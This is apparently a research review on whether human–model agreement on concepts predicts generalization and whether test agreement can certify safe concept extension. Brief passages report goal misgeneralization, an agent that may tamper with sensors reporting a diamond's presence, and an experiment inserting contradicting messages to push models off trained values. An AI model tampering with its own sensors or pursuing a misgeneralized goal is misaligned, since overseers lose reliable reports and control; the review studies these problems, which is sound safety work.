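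Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The most aligned models learned new categories best from a few examples. They also did best on three collections of unusual pictures: ImageNet-A (photographs that tend to fool classifiers), ImageNet-R (which includes paintings and toys), and a set of sketches.

| Accuracy | Five most aligned models | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
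|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| ImageNet-R | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The least aligned models beat the average ones on all three, and the order was the same under two other measures of alignment.

A U-shape makes it hard to judge generalization from the alignment score. If the pattern in the table held for a single model, its accuracy on ImageNet-A would fall from 31% to 10% as its alignment rose from very low to average. Two models with equal accuracy could also have very different alignment scores. To interpret a score, a developer would have to know where the bottom of the U lies, and that may change with the task and the set of models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary, and that where high alignment is impractical, it may be better to avoid alignment altogether.

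The theory doesn't quite explain the data, though. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, but in the test it was at the average of the 491 models. These points match only if the average model agrees with people no more often than chance, which would be surprising for models trained on labels that people chose. If the average were 65% and the least aligned models were at 55%, an answer would give the average model about 0.07 bits of information and the least aligned models less than 0.01. The theory would then predict that the least aligned models learn worst.

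All the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the left arm of the U could partly reflect how that family was trained. The statistical test doesn't settle this, because it correlates performance with the squared distance from average alignment, and that correlation can be positive even if performance rises only when alignment is above average.

The evidence that very high alignment goes with better generalization is stronger, but the relationship is loose. After allowing for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the correlations with the squared measure were between 0.11 and 0.24 on the three unusual collections. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variance in learning from a single example when the new pictures resembled those used to measure alignment. The link was weaker for less familiar material such as greyscale pictures of clothing,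 and weaker still for handwritten digits. Shared causes may also explain part of the relationship, since training on a larger version of ImageNet tended to improve both alignment and learning from few examples.

Later comparisons of models have given mixed results. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models whose representations resemble human brain responses to the same pictures tend to generalize better. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that vision transformers agreed with people more than convolutional networks did on mildly distorted pictures, and less on severely distorted ones.

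### Raising agreement on purpose

In the main intervention study, Muttenthaler and colleagues used AligNet to improve models' scores on most tests of learning from few examples and recognizing unusual pictures, though it is unclear how much human judgments contributed.

The same rise in agreement with people can accompany better or worse performance on other tasks, depending on what else changes in the model. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to fit models to human similarity judgments. Simple transformations brought the models closer to people but made them worse at other tasks. The gLocal method, which adjusts the overall arrangement of the embeddings while preserving which pictures are close together, kept performance the same or improved it slightly.

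The teacher-and-student argument also applies when a machine teaches people. In an experiment with 480 participants, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) found that people generally learned categories better from a machine teacher whose measure of similarity between items was closer to their own. They learned about as well from a teacher that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 as from one that was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8. People's concept prior also mattered. The pattern was less clear when each category was a column in a grid, a shape people seemed not to expect, and they often labelled items by some rule other than similarity to the examples.

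### Learning what people value

Misjudging similarity matters more when a system is learning what not to do. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100, and another 200 rated how similar pairs of actions were.

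A simple learning program then had to find the most moral actions by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions and received that action's score, with a little noise, as its reward. It estimated the scores of other actions from their similarity to the ones it had tried. The similarities came from one of 20 language models and stayed fixed, so the program could learn scores but not which actions were alike. In the first phase, it learned from 25 of the actions. In the second, it chose among the other 25 without further learning.

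Wynn and colleagues used a small example to work out which errors in similarity do most damage. The program knows the scores of two actions, y₀ and y₁, measured from a neutral point of zero, and has to predict the score of a third. If the new action is equally similar to both known ones, the prediction is

predicted score = s × (y₀ + y₁) ÷ (v + k)

where s is the new action's similarity to each known action, k is the similarity between the two known actions, and v is an action's similarity to itself. The value of s determines how much of the known scores carries over. The value of k corrects for double counting, since two nearly identical actions provide little more information than one.

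Suppose both known actions score −30, with v = 1, k = 0.5 and s = 0.6. With these values, the prediction is 0.6 × (−60) ÷ 1.5 = −24. If the program estimates s as 0.3, it predicts −12, an error of 12 points. If it instead underestimates k by the same amount, at 0.2, it predicts −30, an error of 6 points.

In general, an error of size d in s changes the prediction by

d × |y₀ + y₁| ÷ (v + k)

An equal error in k, replacing k with k′, changes it by the same amount multiplied by s ÷ (v + k′). Mistakes about the new action therefore have a larger effect whenever s is less than v + k′. This condition holds if the similarities are positive and no action is more similar to another than to itself.

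The experiment fitted this prediction. The table shows how the program's results on the 25 new actions correlated with three measures of alignment, each using different pairs of actions. A "bad" choice is one that people scored below 50.

| Pairs used to measure alignment | Correlation with average morality score | Correlation with number of bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.63 | −0.69 |
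| Two known actions | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| One known and one new action | 0.77 | −0.77 |

Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, such as honesty, fairness and compassion. Alignment between known and new actions was the best predictor for all of these except difficulty, where it did not help the program generalize. The researchers suggest this is because people differ too much in what they find difficult.

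The program made about 18 bad choices in 1,000 on the new actions when it used people's own similarity ratings, compared with 438 when it used a similarity based only on the length of each description. Wynn and colleagues also moved each language model's similarities step by step towards people's, which improved the results for every model. In separate simulations, programs whose similarities were too far from the true ones did worse than a program that ignored similarity.

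In the learning phase of the morality task, the more aligned programs made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra ones scored just under 50 and that these programs made far fewer choices with scores near zero, which a count of bad choices alone would not show.

### What the derivation leaves out

Assuming that the new action is equally similar to both known actions excludes the situation that matters most for a concept boundary. Near a boundary, a new case typically resembles both something acceptable and something unacceptable. If the two known scores are −20 and 20, they sum to zero, so the simplified formula predicts zero whatever the similarities are, and a mistake about similarity cannot change the prediction.

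The general formula, which allows unequal similarities, gives a different result. Suppose the two known actions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the new action has a similarity of 0.8 to the bad one and 0.4 to the good one. The program predicts −40. If it underestimates the new action's similarity to the bad one by 0.1, it predicts −30. If it instead underestimates the similarity between the two known actions by 0.1, it predicts about −27, a slightly larger error. So when similar cases have opposite scores, misjudging how similar known cases are to each other can distort the prediction as much as misjudging how similar a new case is to them, or more.

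The experiment also covers only a small part of its subject. It used only 50 actions, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Their ratings were averaged, so the experiment did not test how the program handles disagreement between raters. When nine language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, chose actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run. The correlation between alignment and immoral choices was only −0.16, perhaps because the task was too easy for these models.

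The new actions were new only in that the program had not seen their scores. People had already rated how similar they were to the known actions, and the best predictor depends on those ratings, so a developer cannot calculate it for a case nobody has thought of.

### Wrong concepts and wrongly inferred values

A system can also learn values through inverse reinforcement learning, which means watching what someone does and looking for the goals that best explain it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, point out that this goes wrong if the person sees the situation differently from the system. Their example is someone who stands in a bike lane without realizing what it is. An observer who assumes that the person understands bike lanes might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

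Differing concept boundaries can cause the same mistake. Suppose a woman votes to ban vehicles from the park and then cycles through it. A system that counts bicycles as vehicles might infer that she doesn't care about the rule, when she doesn't think it covers bicycles.

Rane and colleagues derive a limit on how much this can cost. If the observer assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world, when in fact the person uses a simpler one, the resulting loss in performance is at most

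γ × R ÷ (1 − γ)² × M

Here R is the largest possible reward, M measures how far the two pictures differ, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. The multiplier γ ÷ (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore greatly reduce the reward over a long plan, although the formula gives only the worst case.

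An experiment tested the idea in small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had notches that a person could walk through but might not notice. In the hardest scenario, a simulated person preferred pink but didn't know about the notches, so they could reach pink in only one of three mazes. A standard program, which assumed the person understood the notches, confidently inferred a preference for yellow. A program that also considered whether the person understood the notches correctly inferred a preference for pink. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got this scenario right, compared with 98% or 99% for the three easier ones.

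The standard program failed even though its own representation of the maze was accurate. It needed a model of how the other person saw the maze, but its own representation didn't have to match theirs. Likewise, a system could draw the boundary of "vehicle" differently from the cyclist and still interpret her vote correctly if it had an accurate model of her boundary. However, Rane and colleagues gave their program both possible ways of seeing the maze in advance. A real system would have to infer which concept a person was using from far more possibilities.

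### Forecasting the effects of training

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, come closest to forecasting generalization. They studied how training a language model to follow one value, such as honesty, changes how closely it follows others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 49 of those values, one at a time.

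They then tested each trained model on scenarios in which two values supported different actions. If a model followed fairness in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on honesty and 70% afterwards, training closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%, so the effect is 0.25. If the share fell from 60% to 45%, it lost a quarter of its starting value, so the effect is −0.25.

Before this training, Liu and colleagues had measured how similar the values were inside the model. For each value, they had the model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, and recorded the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets. They then checked whether training on one value had larger effects on the values whose internal patterns were most similar to its own.

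The best of these methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. No similarity measure could score above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not. For example, training on honesty might change fairness more than training on fairness changes honesty.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The same internal similarities also helped predict how well models kept to their trained values when challenged. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on six values, and tried to make them depart from those values by inserting messages that contradicted them. Versions trained on more similar values kept to them better (a correlation of 0.43).

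Liu and colleagues compared a model's representations with the same model's later behaviour, so they didn't measure agreement with people. Both the representations and the behaviour could be far from human concepts. For example, if a model represented honesty and bluntness as almost the same thing, one could correctly predict that training it on honesty would make it blunt, even though most people distinguish the two. The poor result for written descriptions doesn't show that human similarity judgments would also fail, because a text-embedding model, not people, compared the descriptions.

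### Doubtful cases first, novel cases second

Across these studies, closer agreement with people usually goes with better generalization, but the link is moderate at best and tends to weaken as new cases become less familiar. The evidence is mostly about overall similarity. No published study appears to have measured how well a range of models match people on borderline cases and then tested whether the models that match best also draw boundaries as people do on new borderline cases.

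The closest evidence is still a 2019 experiment in which Peterson and colleagues trained networks on people's votes about what small photographs showed. They also tested the networks on pictures increasingly unlike the training ones. The most distant set contained animals absent from the original categories, such as zebras, counted as horses, and ibexes and gazelles, counted as deer. Training on votes raised average accuracy on this set from 49.4% to 51.4%, about twice the gain on ordinary pictures.

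The networks' probabilities improved more. On the distant set, cross-entropy fell from 2.9 with single labels to 1.8 with people's votes. Giving all ten labels equal probability would score 2.3, better than the networks trained on single labels. Much of this gain could come from being less confident in general, which doesn't require a more human boundary. Peterson and colleagues compared people's votes with other ways of softening labels, but on pictures much closer to the training set. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) found a similar benefit with satellite images. Training on ten experts' votes per image cut the loss on unseen images by about 10% and nearly halved one measure of miscalibration.

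The distant set also includes animals that don't fit any of the ten labels. An ibex is a wild goat and a gazelle is an antelope, so neither is a deer. If people had to choose among the ten labels, many would probably pick "deer", but some might prefer "horse". These pictures are both ambiguous and novel, but the test only measured whether the networks matched a single label chosen by the researchers, so it doesn't show whether the networks' answers split as people's would.

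In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of a classifier that differed in how much they learned to tell categories apart and how much they learned what images look like. Versions that mixed the two came closest to people, both in their uncertainty about the small photographs and in their mistakes on distorted images. However, the networks in the uncertainty test had learned from small photographs and those in the distortion test from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that is uncertain about the same pictures as people also generalizes as they do.

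Another experiment used cases that were both novel and doubtful. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 90 objects, many of them invented, and gave each object a made-up name. They altered the objects step by step, for example by bending their shape or removing parts. Thirty people and five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated from 1 to 7 whether an original and an altered version, shown side by side, could have the same name.

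The models and people broadly agreed about which kinds of alteration mattered, and both found changes of shape less acceptable than changes of texture. But the models kept using the name for altered objects that people rejected. Their ratings could rise and fall with people's even though they applied the name more broadly, just as two people can use different cut-offs for furniture. Tür and colleagues did not test the models on familiar borderline cases, so we can't tell whether such a test would have predicted this difference.

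Newer models can also extend a concept with more confidence than people do. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments for comparing people with models, gives an example from the number game. Given 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought that 41 was likely to belong to the same concept. Every model answered yes in all ten of its runs, because all the numbers are odd. People seem to have allowed for other possibilities, such as numbers in the teens and thirties. *CogGym* presents this as a case of severe disagreement, so the example doesn't show how often models and people differ in this way.

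The missing study would need many models as well as many test items. Researchers would measure how closely each model matched people on familiar borderline cases, then collect fresh human judgments on novel ones and test whether agreement on the first set predicted agreement on the second. They would also have to check that agreement on the familiar borderline cases improved predictions based on general ability and agreement on clear cases. With 20 models, even a simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a link as strong as the one Liu and colleagues found could easily go undetected.

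## Can agreement on test cases certify that a model will extend a concept safely?

A certificate is a justified statement that a model's error stays below a stated limit, over a stated range of cases, with stated confidence. Suppose a city uses an AI system to enforce Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. The system's developer might state, with 95% confidence, that it will misjudge fewer than one in 1,000 of the objects visitors bring to the park this summer. The certificate has to specify the place and period so that people know which cases to test.

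The developer also has to decide what counts as an error. That is easy for cars, but suppose 60% of people call a bicycle a vehicle. The developer could count an answer as wrong if it goes against the majority, if the system's probability is more than 0.2 away from the human share, or if the system answers confidently instead of asking a park keeper. A system that gives "vehicle" a probability of 99% is right by the first definition but wrong by the other two.

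A definition based on the share of people who give each answer also needs many people to judge each case, because with only ten votes, even a perfect system can look wrong.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

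(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes 3,000 random cases without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Reaching 99% confidence in the same limit takes about 4,600 cases. A limit of one in a million would take three million cases at 95% confidence, each with a human answer to compare.

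The rule covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose the model is always wrong about one kind of object, which makes up 0.05% of what visitors bring, and makes no other mistakes. A sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing none of these objects, in which case the model can be certified. The certificate will be correct, because the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if these objects make up 20% of what visitors bring next summer, the model will be wrong 20% of the time.

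A further problem with tests of borderline cases is that researchers choose items because it is unclear whether they belong to the category. If a model has no failures on 3,000 items like rugs and bookends, that puts an upper limit on its failure rate for other items chosen the same way, but not for whatever users ask about.

### From familiar cases to new ones

Learning theorists have tried to bound a model's error in a new setting using what they can measure in an old one. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no classification, and to every rule that a given type of model can learn:

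new error ≤ familiar error + ½D + 4 × √((2V × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ m) + λ

| Term | Meaning | What a tester needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar error | How often the model is wrong in the old setting | Human answers on familiar cases |
| ½D | The largest change, between the two settings, in how often any two learnable rules disagree | Unlabelled cases from both settings |
| The square root | An allowance for sampling error, where m is the number of unlabelled cases from each setting, V measures how flexible the learnable rules are, and 1 − δ is the confidence | Only the sample size and the type of model |
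| λ | The errors in both settings, added together, of the single rule that does best across the two | Human answers on new cases |

The proof compares the model with h*, the best single rule for both settings. The model's error on new cases is at most h*'s error on those cases plus the rate at which the two disagree on them. That rate is at most ½D higher than their rate of disagreement on familiar cases, which is at most the sum of their error rates on familiar cases. The model's error on new cases is therefore at most its error on familiar cases plus ½D plus λ, the sum of h*'s error rates in the two settings. The square root appears because the tester has to estimate D from a sample.

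In Armstrong's example of wolves and foxes, a rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the colour of the ground agree on every training picture. If 30% of the new pictures show wolves on grass or foxes on snow, the rules disagree on those pictures, so ½D is at least 0.3. The bound then allows an error of 30% or more, even for a model that uses shape and makes no mistakes, because it must also hold for a model that uses the colour rule.

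The sampling term can also be large. It is 0.20 at 95% confidence even with V = 10, which describes very simple rules, and 100,000 unlabelled cases from each setting. For large neural networks, the term usually exceeds 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

Agreement tests on familiar cases measure only the error on those cases. A developer who also has unlabelled cases from the new setting can estimate D, but measuring λ requires asking people about new cases. Ben-David and colleagues had in mind applications such as spam filters, where one can reasonably expect a small λ because users mostly agree about what spam is. For a concept that might splinter, the certificate is supposed to establish the size of λ, among other things.

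A better formula would still need assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions about the relationship between the two settings such learning requires. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* proves that without strong prior knowledge about the task, guarantees require prohibitively large samples, even when the correct answer for any given case is the same in both settings.

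### How much of a boundary can tests locate?

Boundary tests can show where a model stops applying a concept. For example, a tester can take a series of objects that shrink gradually from a full-size car to a palm-sized toy and ask the model whether the middle one is a car. The tester then discards the half of the series that the answer settles and asks about the middle of what remains. Each answer halves the uncertain stretch, so ten answers locate the boundary to within 1/2¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the length of the series. The tester can do the same with people and compare the two boundaries.

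This assumes that the answer changes only once along the series and that the answers contain no noise. People's answers are noisiest near the boundary. It takes nearly 400 people to distinguish a 55–45 split from an even one, so locating the human boundary precisely takes much more effort than locating the model's.

A single series of test cases covers only one way in which objects can differ. Suppose that 20 features matter, such as size, speed and power source, and that the tester divides each into ten levels. The grid has 10²⁰ cells. Even if one answer settled a whole cell, testing a million cells per second would take about three million years. Most of these combinations will never exist, but some that don't exist today will be products in ten years.

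The number of tests needed depends heavily on the shape of the boundary. If only three of the 20 features mattered, there would be 1,000 cells to check, although the tester would have to know which three. If all 20 mattered but the boundary were flat, 20 well-chosen points on it would determine the whole boundary, and the tester could locate those points with about 200 answers. So 200 answers may be more than enough or far too few, depending on an assumption about the boundary that the tester cannot verify from those answers.

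### A rule that passes every test

In the original vehicle example, Ann and Cass agreed about the bicycle, and only their answers about a canoe revealed that Cass cared about wheels. Suppose testers now ask about canoes, sledges, hot-air balloons and horses as well as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In this example, people count any manufactured thing that carries people or goods as a vehicle. The model instead counts anything that carries people or goods without walking on legs.

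Both rules count the canoe, the sledge and the balloon as vehicles and exclude the horse. The doubtful cases depend on questions such as whether roller skates really "carry" anyone, which the two rules treat alike. The model could therefore match the exact split among people on every test item. But if a company started selling a walking machine that carries a rider, almost everyone would call it a vehicle, while the system would not and would let it into the park.

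Everything with legs in the test was also alive, so the model's answers could not show which property it was using. Adding more ambiguous items would have helped only if they included something with one property but not the other. Like the wolf on grass, the walking machine is a novel case that people do not find ambiguous.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of real deep learning systems with the same kind of fault. The systems do well in training, then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation.

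### How likely is such a rule?

Critics can fairly reply that the rule about legs is contrived. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, which connects vehicles, machines, animals and riders in many ways. A model that drew the boundary of "vehicle" so oddly would probably also make mistakes about related concepts, and testers would notice them. If people and models share this much structure, a rule that passes every test and then fails may be possible but very unlikely.

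Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) state a version of this reply in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. If the model would have low error in the new setting under every reasonably simple rule that fits the familiar labels, it is more likely that the model does have low error than that the correct rule is very complicated. Armstrong makes a similar bet about human values in his AXRP interview. A system trained on videos of happy people might learn to value such videos, but he thinks the happiness of actual people is also a fairly simple explanation of the data, far simpler than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He calls this a strong belief that he hasn't proved.

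The reply is probably right about most everyday cases, since models would otherwise be far less useful than they are. But certifying a model requires a numerical bound on the chance that it learned a bad rule. By Bayes' rule, a test that a good rule and a bad rule both pass leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. To certify that the chance of a bad rule is below 0.1%, a developer would need evidence that all the bad rules together had less than a thousandth of the prior weight of the rules that pass. Showing that each bad rule is improbable is not enough, because 10,000 bad rules with a probability of one in a million each add up to 1%.

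The evidence must cover the model's prior as well as people's, because what is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers whose training data fitted several rules equally well. Replacing the best network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy in a new setting by up to 20 percentage points. Changing the unlabelled data used in training could also make one design generalize while another did no better than guessing, or the reverse.

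A track record would be better evidence. Researchers could take models that had passed every test at some date and see how they handled kinds of case that appeared later. If the models handled 300 unrelated new kinds without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But this estimate would apply to future kinds of case only if they resemble past ones. Models trained on much the same data would also tend to learn the same bad rules, so testing ten of them would not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

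### Searching for the worst plausible rule

Rosenfeld and Garg turned their principle into a method for bounding the error of an image classifier. It needs labelled familiar cases and unlabelled new ones. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on familiar cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The critic represents the most damaging simple rule that still fits what the model does on familiar cases. The bound is

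new error ≤ familiar error + (disagreement on new cases − disagreement on familiar cases) + sampling term

Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of familiar cases, and the best critic disagrees with it on 15% of new cases and 1% of familiar ones. The bound on the model's error rate on new cases is 2 + 15 − 1 = 16%, plus about 3 points for sampling error with 10,000 cases of each kind at 99% confidence. Unlike the older bound, this one doesn't have to cover every pair of rules, because it concerns a single model.

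The bound holds only if the critic finds at least as much disagreement as the correct rule would produce. That seems to happen often. Across 11 collections of images, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of the tests on models trained in the usual ways. It stayed within the estimates of four earlier methods only 12% to 30% of the time, but those methods were designed to give an accurate estimate rather than a safe limit.

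Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found that when there are more than two labels, the usual objectives for training such critics can favour one that disagrees less than it could, which makes the bound look better than it should. Their corrected objective pushes the critic away from the model's label without specifying how to spread probability over the others. Training with it produced the most disagreement in nearly 80% of 130 comparisons. With either objective, however, the bound failed more often than its stated rate when they asked for high confidence. This may be partly because some of the models were trained in a way that is known to weaken the bound.

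A critic given unlabelled pictures of walking machines might discover the rule about life and warn that the model could be wrong about those machines, but no critic can search for disagreement on cases that nobody has collected.

### Training on the measure

Domain-adversarial training weakens the bound. It pushes a network to represent familiar and new cases so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. This makes it hard for a critic to agree with the model on one group and disagree on the other, so the measured disagreement shrinks whether or not the model has improved. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that their bound would be less reliable for these models, and the share of tests in which it held fell from 98.9% to 75%.

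Agreement scores also become weaker evidence once a developer trains on the test items. If a model agrees with people about rugs and bookends before it is trained on their answers, that is some evidence that it learned a human-like boundary from its other training data. After that training, it may have learned only those answers. The training may still have improved the boundary elsewhere, as training on human votes did in several experiments, but the developer can only find out by testing the model on new items.

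Repeated testing can have a similar effect even if no model trains on the test. A model that fails on 0.1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 cases in a test. If a developer trains 20 such models and releases one that passes every case, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer could correct for this by testing each model to 99.75% confidence, which takes about 6,000 cases. It is much harder to correct for training that has changed what the score measures.

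### When people have no settled answer

Each new case so far has had a human answer, even if nobody had collected it yet, but some cases may have none. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that people hold pieces of values, defined across the situations they have met or imagined, and that these pieces contradict one another when anyone tries to formalize them. He doesn't think there is a true essence of human value for an AI system to find. Starting from people's specific preferences and extending them might give different results from starting with their views about what their preferences should be.

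He also gives the encouraging example of the declaration that "all men are created equal", which eventually supported votes for women. Its drafters did not intend this, but most people now see it as a good extension of the idea. A certificate written in 1776 could not have treated that extension as correct. If it had defined errors by what people thought at the time, a system that recommended votes for women would have failed.

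A developer can partly avoid the problem by defining an error as a confident answer where people have none. The system then passes if it recognizes such questions and leaves them to people. Certifying this is useful, but it doesn't show how the system would extend the concept, because people decide those cases.

### Rejecting, ranking and deferring

Agreement tests are better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. If a model confidently labels one wolf on grass a fox, that refutes the claim that it recognizes wolves wherever they stand, even if the picture wasn't chosen at random. Refuting a claim about a failure rate does require a random sample. If the claimed rate is 0.1% and the model fails on ten of 3,000 random cases, the claim is almost certainly false, because a model with that rate would fail ten or more times in only about one of every 1,000 such tests. Controversial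 stimuli are an efficient way to find reasons to reject a model.

Tests can also rank models. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) argues that one model's good fit to human behaviour shows at most that such a fit is possible, and that researchers learn more by comparing models. The paper is about explaining human thought, but the point also applies to choosing a model. Suppose two models give the same answer on 960 of 1,000 cases, and people agree with model A on 28 of the other 40 and with model B on 12. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The result shows that A is the better choice for cases like these, but not that it is safe. The ranking can change on other kinds of case, and fitting models to human answers before comparing them can hide which was originally closer to people.

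A third use is deciding when to ask a person. A model's own uncertainty helps with familiar doubtful cases, but it can fail badly on novel ones, such as the wolf on grass. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows this with a simple classifier whose training data contain a misleading feature that usually occurs with the right one. The classifier becomes highly confident over a large region where it is wrong, so a system that refers only uncertain cases to people never refers any from that region.

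*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) proposes training classifiers to disagree with the model on a batch of new cases while still classifying familiar ones correctly. If they disagree much more than they would on another familiar batch, the new cases probably differ from the familiar ones in a way that matters, and the operator can stop relying on the model until people have looked at them.

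Marchant and colleagues tried this on a heart disease dataset with five levels of severity. They scored how well the test separated batches of changed cases from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their corrected objective scored 0.91 on batches of ten patients and 0.98 on batches of 20, compared with 0.82 and 0.91 for the older objective. This is one small dataset, and the test flags a whole batch without showing which patients the model is wrong about, but detecting a change after ten cases could still prevent a lot of harm.

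### Asking people to choose between rival rules

A developer can also look for different ways to extend a concept and let a person choose among them. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. train several classifiers that all fit the labelled familiar cases but give different answers on unlabelled new ones, then use a few human labels to pick one. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a related method, D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible on other data.

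The human part can be cheap. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives the number of random labels needed to pick the best of N classifiers as

labels = 2 × (ln(2N) − ln δ) ÷ Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best and the second best, and 1 − δ is the confidence. With two classifiers and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.5 takes about 35 labels and a gap of 0.2 about 220. If one of the two is simply right, a single reliable answer about a case on which they disagree is enough.

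Armstrong's method is the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as reproducing a human concept in a new setting using labelled cases from the old setting and only unlabelled cases from the new one. ACE starts with two classifiers trained on the same labels and amplifies the slight differences that arise between them by chance.

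Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, and the developer assumes that the rival rules disagree on at least 10% of them. ACE finds the 50 pictures that the first classifier is most likely to label a wolf and the second a fox, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse labels. It trains both classifiers to be more confident in those answers, then repeats the process. If all goes well, one classifier will come to rely on the animal and the other on the ground. ACE leaves the remaining pictures alone, because two sensible rules should agree on most pictures. The method of Lee and colleagues instead trains the classifiers to give statistically independent answers, and D-BAT trains them to disagree on every new picture.

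Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on pictures of land birds and water birds, most of which appear against a matching background. Ordinary training gave 84.7% accuracy on average and 51.1% on the worst combination of bird and background. One of ACE's two classifiers raised these to 92.8% and 70.9%, while the other learned to recognize the background with 90.7% accuracy. The researchers used the true test labels to decide which was the bird classifier, so these results hold only if a person would have chosen correctly.

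ACE was also tested on a problem closer to AI safety, in which an agent may tamper with the sensors that report whether, for example, a diamond is still in its vault. The rival concepts are "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that it is there". ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on the diamond task. On a second task, it beat the simpler methods but not the best one. It did this without using any sensor readings that the agent could have altered.

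Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let a person choose the goal in *CoinRun*, the game whose players learned to run right instead of going for the coin. Their method, ACE, used 50 new levels with the coin in random places, and no rewards, to produce two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person can pick the correct one by choosing between two pictures. The player then practised on the new levels using its own estimate of the chosen goal.

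| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals equally | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7% |

One human choice clearly helped, and even without it, pursuing both goals was better than committing to the wrong one. But this evidence comes from a single game, and Armstrong and colleagues do not report how often a player trained on the true goal in the new levels would get the coin. We therefore cannot tell how much of the remaining 28% is due to a faulty goal and how much to difficult levels.

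All these methods depend on which unlabelled cases they are given. Armstrong explains why in the AXRP interview, using his pictures of one digit above another. A system will learn to separate top from bottom if the new pictures combine different top and bottom digits, but left from right if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another. If two features always occur together in the new data, the methods will not produce rival rules based on them.

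Performance also depends on the proportion of new cases on which the rival rules disagree. Benoit and colleagues found that the method of Lee and colleagues works best when the rules disagree on half of the new cases, while D-BAT works best when they disagree on all of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. ACE works over a wider range, but Daniels and colleagues found that it does poorly if the developer assumes more disagreement than there is. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant to the concept.

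Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from generating more than two rivals. They also point out that choosing between candidates cannot make up for a missing rule. For example, if a developer offered the park keeper one rule about legs and another about wheels, the keeper would not reject the walking machine's rider under either, and could not choose the rule that people actually use.
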